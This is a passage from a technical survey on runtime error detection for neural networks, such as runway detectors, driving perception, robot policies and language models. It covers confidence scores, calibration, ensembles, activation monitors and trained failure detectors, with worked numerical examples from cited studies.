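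Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the new version on the recorded sensor data, the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the kept positions alone. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false emergency braking, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

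### Adapting the rules to each task

Consistency rules depend on how objects behave in a particular task, so engineers have to rewrite them for each new task. Kang and colleagues suggest a time window of one second for television footage, but 30 seconds for a model that distinguishes walking from cycling. They did not use the flicker rule on their driving data, which had only two images per second. A model that examines a single X-ray has no sequence of images to compare. Ferreira and colleagues note that building such knowledge into a model takes a lot of expert effort for every new task and seems to cause more false alarms.

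Many false alarms come from real changes that happen quickly. A car's indicator that flashes 90 times a minute switches on or off three times a second, so a limit of one change per second would reject every working indicator. A pedestrian who gets on a bicycle really does change class. A car 4.5 metres long, passing at 50 km/h, hides a pedestrian behind it for about a third of a second, and a flicker rule with a one-second window would flag the correct predictions as an error. Shortening the window to 0.2 seconds would prevent this false alarm but miss any real detection gap longer than that.

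## Detecting errors from the model's confidence and internal activity

Consistency rules need several images or sensors, and engineers have to adapt them to each task. A neural network computes a confidence score and thousands of internal values for each image, and a monitor can use these to check the network's output on a single image, without rules about how runways or pedestrians behave. Most such monitors need no examples of the network's failures, because engineers fit them to the ordinary training data or set a threshold on the confidence score.

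### The largest softmax probability

The simplest detector rejects a prediction if its confidence score is below a threshold. This score is the largest softmax probability:

s(x) = maxᵢ ( e^*z*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*z*ⱼ ).

Suppose a network sorts images into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.95, while scores of 3, 2 and 1 give only 0.67. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor accepts the first prediction and rejects the second.

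Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well a model's confidence detects its errors. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Images | Error rate | AUROC | Average confidence when wrong |
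|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

The score ranks predictions well, but its value is misleading because wrong answers about digits had an average confidence of 86%. As with the error detectors for chest X-rays, a good ranking also doesn't mean most alarms are correct. For the photographs in 10 classes, right predictions outnumbered wrong ones by 19 to 1, and the alarms' precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was only 43%.

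### Confident mistakes

One reason for misplaced confidence is that softmax uses an exponential function, so a modest change in the raw scores can make a doubtful answer seem certain. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the scores gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Training adds to the problem. The usual loss function is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without correcting any answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a phase of training in which a network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its loss on the same images rose because its probabilities were getting worse.

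Softmax also divides a total of 1 among the known classes, even if none of them fits. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits. The networks labeled around 4,000 of the 10,000 pictures as digits with a confidence of at least 0.95.

The runway detector can make a confident mistake on an ordinary image. If a taxiway produces nearly the same internal values as a runway, it also produces nearly the same confidence. If the detector misses a runway, it draws no box, so there is no confidence score to check.

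### Temperature scaling

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. To measure the mismatch, engineers group predictions by confidence and take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these differences, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

Temperature scaling reduces this error by dividing all raw scores by the same number T before applying softmax. Engineers choose T using labelled images held out from training. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, and the calibration error fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. The predicted classes stay the same because the division doesn't change which score is largest.

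Better calibration does little to help a monitor find errors, however. The table shows four images in the three-class example.

| Raw scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 0.947 | 0.766 |
| 5, 2, 2 | 0.909 | 0.691 |
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.881 | 0.727 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.665 | 0.506 |

Temperature scaling lowers every confidence here but hardly changes the order. Only the two middle images swap places, because the image with scores of 10, 8 and 0 has one strong rival class and the other has two weaker ones. A monitor that rejects the least confident quarter of the images rejects the same image before and after scaling. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes the ranking as unchanged by temperature scaling. This is exactly true for two classes, where confidence depends only on the gap between the scores, and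 approximately true for more.

A model that is right 80% of the time and outputs a confidence of 0.8 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but engineers can't use its confidence to tell errors from correct answers. Calibration still helps engineers interpret a threshold. If a calibrated model outputs 0.9, they can expect about one error in ten such predictions, as long as the images in operation resemble those they used to choose T.

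### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A single network may be confident by accident, so engineers can use an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. They average the networks' softmax outputs, so the confidence falls when the networks disagree. Researchers had already used ensembles to improve accuracy, and *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced them as a way to estimate a network's uncertainty.

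Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical justification for using it to measure uncertainty. Engineers leave dropout on during operation and run the same image through the network several times, each time with different neurons switched off. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses 20 such passes and measures their disagreement as

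H(average prediction) − average of H(single prediction),

where H is the entropy of the class probabilities.

Suppose there are two classes and every pass gives the first class a probability of 0.6. Both terms are 0.97 bits, so the disagreement is zero. If half the passes give 0.95 and the other half 0.25, the average is again 0.6, but the disagreement is 0.42 bits. The network consistently treats the image as ambiguous in the first case, whereas its answer in the second depends on which neurons are switched off.

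Both methods take extra computation. Five networks need five times the memory and processing of one. If one pass of the runway network took 60 milliseconds, 20 passes in a row would take 1.2 seconds, during which an aircraft at 140 knots covers about 86 metres. Using dropout only before the last layer, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* does, can save most of this time, because the earlier layers then give the same result on every pass and need to run only once.

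Neither method finds an error that all the passes or networks share. *SECURE-AI* (2026) studies a network that detects coughs in sound recordings. Over 20 passes with dropout, the average entropy was 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for right ones, so the network's wrong predictions were more confident on average. Keeping only the most confident half of the predictions reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. The network had made the same false detections on every pass. This result comes from one model and one set of recordings, but it shows that engineers need to test an uncertainty score on real errors before they rely on it.

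### Patterns of active neurons

A monitor can also check the network's internal activity. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its combined input is positive, so each neuron is either on or off for a given image. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded the on-off patterns in a layer near the output for every training image the network classified correctly, and stored them separately for each class. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

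An exact match is often too strict, so the monitor can tolerate a few differences. With a tolerance of one neuron, the stored pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000. The researchers tested this on a network that misclassified 119 of 10,000 handwritten digits, using a layer of 40 neurons. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Neurons that may differ | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share of errors caught |
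|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

A higher tolerance makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. The results looked better for stop signs, where 54.54% of the alarms were correct at a tolerance of three neurons. But the published percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 240 images, in which the monitor would have raised 11 alarms, six of them correct.

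### Boxes around feature values

On-off patterns discard the size of each activation. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps this information by recording each neuron's smallest and largest values for each class. These limits form a box for each class, with one dimension per neuron. The researchers designed the method to detect objects of unknown classes, but a monitor can also use it to look for ordinary errors.

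One of their examples has only two neurons, whose values serve as two features. Four correctly classified training inputs of one class have the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Now suppose the network assigns three new inputs to this class:

| New input | First feature | Second feature | Monitor's decision |
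|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.47) | Inside | Inside | Accept |
| (0.45, 0.60) | Inside | Too high | Reject |
| (0.20, 0.40) | Too low | Too low | Reject |

The check is fast because it needs only two comparisons per neuron. In Henzinger and colleagues' tests, it took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, even with several layers. Engineers can enlarge the boxes if there are too many false alarms. Enlarging this one by 10% around its centre raises the upper limit of the second feature from 0.51 to 0.513.

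A box can also be too large, with corners that contain no training examples. To reduce this empty space, the researchers divide each class into clusters of similar examples and draw a box around each cluster.

A single misclassified training example can greatly enlarge a box. Suppose the network misclassified a fifth input from the same class, with features (0.10, 0.35). If engineers include it, the box extends from 0.10 to 0.52 on the first feature and from 0.35 to 0.51 on the second, about five times its original area. The monitor then accepts the new input at (0.20, 0.40), which it rejected before.

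Guérin and colleagues measured this effect in the same 54 experiments in which they tested a perfect detector of unusual inputs. They fitted a simple box monitor, without clusters, first to all training images and then only to those that the network classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the monitor's mean recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, a gain that was consistent across the experiments. Mean precision stayed at 0.68, although a statistical test found a loss too slight to change the rounded average. Leaving these images out takes no extra work, since engineers already know which training images the network gets wrong. The recall of 0.77 probably overstates how well the monitor would find errors on ordinary images, because the tests also contained new classes, altered photographs and deliberate attacks.

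### Distance to class centres

A monitor can measure how far an input's features lie from the centre of the predicted class instead of drawing a box. In Henzinger and colleagues' example, the four training inputs of the first class have their centre at (0.40, 0.48), and the second class has its centre at about (0.01, 0.32). The network assigned the input at (0.20, 0.40) to the first class, but that input is slightly closer to the second centre (a distance of 0.21) than to the first (0.22), which is a reason to suspect that the prediction is wrong.

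This simple distance treats all features alike. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues used for image statistics, avoids this. It works best when each class forms a single oval cloud of points, whereas clustered boxes can also fit a class that splits into separate groups.

*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) applies the idea to the network's output. Its method computes a centre for each class from the softmax probabilities of correct predictions, and answers "unknown" if a new output is too far from the class centre. A cautious threshold is the smallest distance at which the network got a training example wrong.

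### Limits without a stated meaning

A box monitor looks like a rule. In temporal logic, engineers could write the first feature's limits as

G ( 0.30 ≤ feature 1 ≤ 0.52 ),

which has the same form as the robot's speed limit. But engineers derive the speed limit from a hazard, and they can explain why driving faster is dangerous. The value 0.52 is only the largest one that occurred among the training examples. Nobody knows what harm would follow at 0.53, or whether any would. A different set of training images would give a different limit, and after retraining the same neuron might respond to something else entirely.

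Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, acknowledge that monitors for neural networks check surrogates for the required properties, not the properties themselves. An alarm therefore doesn't always mean that the network is wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2018) argue that their monitor should be easier to certify because its alarms are always genuine, in the sense that the pattern is always new. In the digit test at a tolerance of two neurons, however, the network's answer was right in 41 of the 60 alarms, and 100 of its 119 errors raised no alarm.

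Geissler and colleagues' limits on activations have the same form, and they caught bit flips but not ordinary misclassifications.

The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes how engineers can use formal verification to try to prove that no combination of values inside the box leads to a specified unsafe output. The proof covers only the layers after the box, which makes it much easier than verifying the whole network. During operation, the monitor checks whether the values stay inside the box, as the proof assumes. This works for outputs that engineers can describe as unsafe in advance, such as an extreme steering command. It can't establish that the network has located a runway correctly, because that depends on the image.

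### Checking for runway features inside the network

Internal values would be more informative if engineers knew what they represented. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* tries to identify what they represent in a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers found 512 recurring directions, or features, in these numbers, so that a combination of eight of them describes each patch fairly accurately.

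The training images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures. Some features were about equally common in all four, and those the researchers inspected responded to threshold markings, runway edges or the horizon. Others were more common in some sources and reflected the colours or textures of those sources. The researchers classed the more evenly distributed half of the features as content and the rest as style. Content features had about 82% of the total weight in the network's final stage.

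The monitor checks which features are present and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ)),

where aⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 otherwise. The constant b can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative, so each feature the monitor finds can only increase its trust in the prediction. Suppose b is −3 and three runway features have weights of 1.5, 1 and 2. If all three are present, p is 0.82. If only the first is present, p falls to 0.18. An engineer can then look up which features were missing, which a box or a distance doesn't reveal in understandable terms.

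With 34 of the 512 features, 78% of them content features, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. But the test compared image sections that contained the runway with sections where all four runway corners were outside the frame. The result therefore shows that the monitor can recognize a missing runway, not that it can detect wrongly placed corners when the runway is in view. The researchers also used sections without a runway to fit the monitor, so it needed examples of what to reject.

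Such a monitor could still help in a two-stage system. The network is designed to work on the part of the image with the runway, which another program cuts out first. If that program cut out a field instead, the runway features would probably be missing. A taxiway would be harder to catch because it also has edges and tarmac.

The researchers call an image without the required features "out-of-model-scope", but Guérin and colleagues use the term differently. If an image has every runway feature but the network places a corner badly, the image is in scope by this monitor's definition and out of scope by theirs. The two definitions can differ considerably in practice. A version of the network trained from scratch relied on content features almost as much as the main version, at 80%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

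### Comparisons on current models

Recent tests mostly favour the simplest signal, the model's confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares several signals for a network that sorts images into ten classes. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.923 for finding errors, compared with 0.822 for distance to the predicted class's centre. Wrong predictions lay farther from the centre on average, but combining this distance with the confidence-based scores made the detector worse.

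In a much larger comparison, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 19 existing scores on networks that recognize 1,000 kinds of object. The table gives the average AUROC for three of these networks over 77 sets of difficult images, including blurred photographs, drawings and unusual views.

| Signal | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
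| Largest raw score | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Agreement with nearby training examples of each class | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance to class centres | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearby training examples of any class | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing on the first network but reasonable on the other two, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that the method will work on another. The largest raw score did worse than the softmax probability because it ignores the scores of the other classes. In the three-class example, the image with scores of 10, 8 and 0 has the highest raw score but only the third-highest softmax probability.

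Shin and Kim also explain why distances add so little. Training arranges the internal features so that the final layer can separate the classes. The confidence score already reflects that separation, so a distance in the same feature space mostly repeats the same information. But confidence is a single number, and on the first network, small changes in 767 of 768 independent feature directions leave it almost unchanged. Shin and Kim look for additional information there by removing the directions in which the features vary most, then measuring how unusual the remainder is compared with correctly classified training examples of the predicted class.

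Combining this measure with confidence raised the AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4. Across five networks, the combination had an AUROC at least as high as confidence alone in 379 of 385 comparisons and was negligibly worse in the other six. The measure adds only about 50 microseconds per image, so engineers have little reason to leave it out, though it helps little where confidence already works well. It also misses errors in which the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class, which could include a taxiway that the network represents just like a runway.

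Even a useful confidence score can fail to separate some errors from correct answers. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The network failed on 64% of the image pairs in the least confident quarter and only 6% in the most confident. Within each quarter, though, confidence was little better than chance at separating failures from successes, partly because predictions in the same quarter have similar scores. Raising the threshold within the most confident quarter would therefore mainly reject correct answers.

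No single score is best at detecting errors in every case. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a benchmark on medical images in which the best score varied with the setting. *ViLU* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 13 collections of labelled images. CLIP's confidence detected errors well without temperature scaling, but methods that learned from data about the model's uncertainty or mistakes did better.

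## Training a detector on examples of failure

Confidence scores and feature boxes flag unusual predictions, which may or may not be wrong. Engineers can also train a supervised error detector on examples of a network's predictions that people have already marked as right or wrong. Roboticists call this method introspection. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) traces the idea to work before deep learning, in which researchers trained a classifier to judge whether another program had correctly estimated a person's pose.

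### The procedure

Training such a detector takes four steps:

1. Run the finished network on labelled images that it was not trained on.
2. Mark each prediction 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Train a second model to predict the mark.
4. Test the second model on labelled images that neither model has seen.

The marks record whether each prediction was right or wrong, which is what the perfect monitor would decide, so the detector learns to imitate that monitor. It outputs a probability p that the prediction is wrong. The loss is usually −log p when the prediction is wrong and −log(1 − p) when it is right. If p is 0.1, the loss is 0.105 for a right prediction and 2.3 for a wrong one, so training mainly penalizes confident misjudgements.

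For an object detector such as the runway network, the second model can also estimate the IoU itself. Rahman and colleagues describe one that does this without ground truth. Other such models search the network's internal values for objects it missed, which its confidence scores can't reveal.

The detector can work from the image, the network's output, its internal values (activations) or a combination. If a supplier keeps the network's details secret, engineers may have only the image and the output. Ferreira and colleagues expect image-only detectors to improve if they can also use the activations. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* presents a detector that is added to an existing classifier and also estimates how uncertain its own scores are. Its developers compared it with other methods on 125 data sets and found it effective.

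Engineers can instead train one network to classify and reject at the same time. Ferreira and colleagues point out that changing the monitor then requires retraining the whole network, and that safety engineers can't add such a monitor to a network they downloaded.

### A shortage of mistakes

Labelled training images are the most obvious source of examples, but a good network gets almost all of them right. One network that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. A detector that accepted every prediction would be right on 99.75% of these images but catch no errors.

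To prevent this, engineers can train the detector on equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. Each of the 127 errors then appears about 390 times as often as each correct prediction. But a large network can memorize 127 images without learning what they have in common.

The errors a network makes on its training images also differ from those it makes in use. Training has already adjusted the network to these images, so the remaining mistakes tend to be on odd pictures or wrongly labelled ones. On new images, the network also fails on ordinary pictures that it would have classified correctly if it had trained on them. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a network that classified 95.56% of its training images correctly but only 65.96% of held-out images. Most of its failures on new images therefore had no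 counterpart among its errors on the training set.

Corbière and colleagues eased the shortage of failure examples by training the detector to estimate the probability that the network gave to the true class. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.40 and "vehicle" 0.05. If the person is a cyclist, the network is wrong and the target is 0.40. If the person is a pedestrian, the network is right, but the target of 0.55 still shows that it was a close call. The detector can therefore learn from near misses among the correct predictions. With three classes, the prediction is always right if the target is above 1/2 and always wrong if it is below 1/3.

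On small photographs in ten classes, this detector's alarms had an average precision of 49.9% across all levels of recall, compared with 48.0% for a detector trained on right-or-wrong labels and 45.4% for the network's own confidence.

### Held-out images

Images that engineers keep out of the network's training give more realistic errors, but collecting enough errors this way takes many labelled images. A network that is wrong 6.3% of the time needs about 16,000 extra images to produce 1,000 errors, and one that is wrong 1% of the time needs 100,000. Training the network on those images instead would probably make it more accurate.

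Corbière and colleagues compared the two sources by holding back 10% of the images. The table gives the average precision of the alarms. Average precision depends on how many errors there are, so the rows can't be compared.

| Images | Detector trained on training images | Detector trained on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| House numbers | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 49.9% | 48.9% |
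| Photographs, 100 classes | 73.7% | 73.9% |

Held-out images helped only in the last row, and only slightly. The errors they provide are realistic, but a detector learns little from them if there are too few. The digit network was right more than 97% of the time, so 6,000 held-out digits contained fewer than 180 errors. With 100 classes, the 5,000 held-out photographs contained about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the 45,000 training photographs did. The runway network has an error rate of about 20%, so 5,000 held-out images would contain about 1,000 errors.

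A detector trained this way learns the errors that are common in the conditions where the images were collected. It will miss rare failures, because even a large held-out set may contain only one or two examples of each.

### Deliberately degraded images

Engineers can produce as many failures as they like by spoiling good images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a self-driving car's speed-sign classifier, which was right on 98% of 4,110 test images. They added haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel x with a haze colour C:

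x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

With a haze colour of 200 and a haze strength of ε = 0.4, a dark pixel of 50 becomes 110 and a bright pixel of 200 stays the same, so the contrast between them falls from 150 to 90. At ε = 0.8, the strongest haze used, the contrast falls to 30.

Five levels of haze and five of blur made 25 versions of the test set, with 102,750 images in total. The researchers measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and gave every image in that version the same label:

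| Classifier's accuracy | Versions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40 to 70% | 7 | Limit the top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop or hand over to a person |

They trained a second network on 82,200 of the images to predict the label. It was right on 92% of the other 20,550 images. Always answering "drive normally" would have been right on about 60% of them.

The labels describe the viewing conditions, not the individual predictions, so the roughly 80 signs that the classifier misread without haze or blur are all labeled "drive normally". The monitor also learns to accept the misread signs from a version with an accuracy of 75%. It therefore learns to recognize when haze and blur make the classifier unreliable, and does so more directly than a limit on image contrast can, but it will miss a misread sign in clear air.

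The test was also fairly easy. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the monitor had already trained on the same amounts of haze and blur, and probably on other versions of the same signs. Real haze is uneven and may come with rain or glare. The researchers plan to study more realistic changes.

### How much to degrade an image

Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, marked individual predictions instead and compared several ways of producing errors. They trained each detector on one of three kinds of image: unaltered photographs, photographs with noise, blur, spatter or stronger colours, and adversarial images. They kept all versions of a photograph in either the training set or the test set, so no detector was tested on a photograph used to train it. They scored each detector by averaging the percentage of wrong predictions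 it classified as wrong and the percentage of right predictions it classified as right, so guessing scores 50%.

Detectors trained on adversarial images did best on average across all three kinds. For a network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of object, the best version scored 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the strongest competing method and 65.1% for a threshold on the network's confidence.

The detector learned much more from small changes to images than from large ones. On photographs in ten classes, it scored 74.3% when trained on attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. With a limit of 8/255, it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Han and Zhang attribute this to slightly altered images lying close to the boundary between the network's right and wrong answers. A tiny change causes an error only if the network was already close to making one, whereas a large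 change can make it fail on almost any picture.

A score of 70.4% is still modest. Suppose the detector correctly labeled 70.4% of both the right and the wrong predictions on ordinary photographs, of which this network misclassifies about 24%. Among 1,000 photographs, it would catch 168 of 239 errors and wrongly flag 225 correct predictions. It may also score below 70.4% on ordinary photographs, because only one of the nine types of test image was unaltered.

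The detectors worked almost as well on a network with a different architecture as on the one whose errors they were trained on. Part of what they learn must therefore be which pictures are hard for any network trained on the same data. This helps when engineers replace the network, although the new one also makes errors that the old detector wasn't trained on.

### Simulators and human takeovers

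A simulator records where it draws the runway, so a program can check every prediction without human help. Engineers can also generate rare or dangerous situations, such as a low sun behind a wet runway. The detector then learns how the network fails on simulated images, but it will miss failures caused by things the simulator leaves out, such as rubber marks or a scratched lens. If the training set mixes real and simulated images and most of the errors come from the simulated ones, the detector may also learn to predict errors by recognizing the simulator's textures rather than the causes of failure.

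Ferreira and colleagues describe a method that learns to predict when a person will take control of a self-driving car, using camera images and vehicle data recorded before past takeovers in real driving. Rahman and colleagues describe a related method that predicts whether a scene is hazardous for a network that chooses speed and steering. Its developers argue that the network's failures are not random, because heavy traffic, complicated junctions and bad weather make them more likely.

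A takeover is a less precise label than an incorrect bounding box. Drivers sometimes take over as a precaution when the network is right, and they ignore errors that don't affect the car's movement. They may not notice an error at all, or may notice it late, as the operator in Tempe did about a second before the crash. The detector therefore learns what made attentive drivers uneasy, and it will miss the kinds of errors they overlooked. The log also doesn't show when the problem began, so engineers have to decide how many seconds before the takeover count as a failure.

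Failures can also depend on location. Rahman and colleagues describe a robot that used its record from earlier visits to a location to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and drove itself only where the predicted performance was good enough. An airline could keep a similar record for each runway, but it would have no data on an airport the aircraft had never visited.

### Labels from a written rule

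The shortage of examples is much less serious when a program can calculate the label. The factory robot in the braking example needs 1.5 metres to stop from 2 m/s. At that speed, it will hit a wall 1.4 metres away but can stop before one 1.6 metres away. A program can generate millions of combinations of speed and distance and label each one correctly.

This robot doesn't need a learned monitor because one formula gives the answer, but other systems have no such formula. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) studied six of these, including an artificial pancreas, a cruise controller and a helicopter model with 29 variables. For each system, a formal rule defines the forbidden states. The monitor must predict whether the system can reach one within a set time, early enough to switch to a safe controller.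 Exact checking is too slow to run during operation, so the researchers ran it in advance and trained a neural network on the results.

For most systems, 20,000 states were labelled. A simulator labelled the states of systems whose future depends only on their present state. The other two systems needed a solver that examines all possible futures, which took about 1.5 minutes per 100 states for the cruise controller and 4 minutes for a set of water tanks. At those rates, labelling 20,000 states takes about 5 hours for the cruise controller and 13 hours for the water tanks.

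The networks were right on 99.68% of new states on average. The researchers then trained an error detector for each network on held-out states. For five of the six systems, this set had about 6,000 states and probably fewer than 30 errors, so even here the detectors had few mistakes to learn from. They still caught 99.53% of the errors on average, but they were very cautious, rejecting about 470 of every 10,000 test states when the networks were wrong on only about 32.

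The researchers could generate examples at will, so they drew new random states, kept those that the detector rejected, calculated their labels and retrained both models. In the best case, errors fell from 15 to 4 in 10,000 and rejections from 3.46% to 0.51%. Adding the same number of ordinary random states instead left 12 errors in 10,000 and raised rejections to 5.15%. The method works because it collects examples where the network is unsure.

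Engineers can't do the same with runway photographs. They can find images the network is unsure about, but a person has to draw the correct box on each. They also can't request a real photograph halfway between a taxiway the network recognizes and one it mistakes for a runway.

Calculated labels are correct for the mathematical model of the system, so if the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the monitor learns the wrong stopping distance. The monitor also needs to know the system's state, and Bortolussi and colleagues leave noisy and incomplete measurements to future work.

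### Robots that follow instructions

Recent work applies error detectors to robots controlled by a single large network. This network, called a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove", and outputs the robot's next movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. Their failures provide plenty of training examples for a detector, but the detector must also work on tasks outside its training data.

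*SAFE* recorded successful and failed attempts and labeled each attempt as a whole, so nobody had to mark the moment when one went wrong. At every step, it saved the values from the model's last hidden layer. It then trained a small network, with one or two layers, to turn these values into a failure score that adds up over time. When a robot dropped a pot halfway through a task, the model's internal values moved into a region shared by failures at other tasks.

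The table gives the AUROC of several signals for telling failed attempts from successful ones in simulation.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely part of a movement | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement between ten sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Trained classifier | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first row covers only two of the four combinations of model and simulator, because the other models don't produce movements in separate parts. The distance measure matched the classifier on familiar tasks, but its performance dropped more on new ones, which suggests it had stored details of particular tasks.

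Detection by disagreement did not get worse on new tasks, since it needs no training on failures. But sampling ten movements instead of one made two of the models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, while the classifier added less than a millisecond. For one model, a disagreement measure that compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, again with ten samples, scored 0.85 on new tasks, while the classifier in the table scored 0.80.

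The classifier therefore works, within limits, on tasks it was not trained on. The new tasks came from the same collections and used the same robots as the training tasks. In three of the four combinations, developers had already fine-tuned the robot model on that collection, so the robot model may already have been trained on the tasks that were new to the classifier. The researchers also trained and tested the classifier on a real arm with 13 tasks, where it did best among the methods they compared. They don't know whether a classifier trained in simulation would work on a real robot, or whether one trained on one type of robot would work on another.

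Other detectors, such as those in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learn only from successful attempts. When *SAFE* adapted that paper's two best methods to use failures as well, their scores fell from 0.80 to 0.71 and from 0.75 to 0.66 on new tasks. A robot that often receives new instructions will often be in unfamiliar situations without failing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore describes a detector that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned movements are also uncertain over a short period. This detector would not stop a robot just because it was in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it would miss a mistake if the robot's planned movements showed little uncertainty.

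Three papers from 2026 continue this work. *VLA-FAIL* studies models fine-tuned for particular tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* uses hidden values to predict failures and identify their type. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* looks for the signs of failure within a recorded attempt, which matters because a failure label for the whole attempt also covers the part that went well.

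### Wrong answers from language models

Many of the methods used in the robot detectors come from work on language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time. The simplest signal is again the probability the model assigns to each word or fragment, but it is weak, partly because a model can divide probability among several ways of phrasing the same correct answer.

Comparing several answers to the same question avoids this problem. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year an airport opened. If it writes "1974" five times and "It opened in 1974" five times, all ten answers form one group and the entropy is zero. If eight answers mean 1974, one 1971 and one 1982, the entropy is 0.92 bits. According to *SAFE*, such comparisons detect wrong answers better than the probabilities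 of single fragments, but the model has to answer several times. Like repeated passes with dropout, the comparisons also miss any error that the model makes every time.

A classifier that uses a model's hidden values needs only one answer from the model to check for an error. To train it, engineers ask the model questions with known answers, mark each reply as right or wrong, and teach the classifier to predict the mark from the hidden values. *SAFE* describes this method as simple, efficient and effective for language models, although its experiments cover only robots. Marking is easy when the answer is a date but much harder when it is a long report, in which some statements may be right and others wrong.

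A classifier trained on geography questions might learn a general sign that the model can't answer a question correctly, or it might learn only which geography questions are hard. In either case, it would score well on new geography questions. To find out which it learned, engineers have to keep whole subjects out of the training data, as *SAFE* did with whole tasks, and test the classifier on those subjects.

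## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

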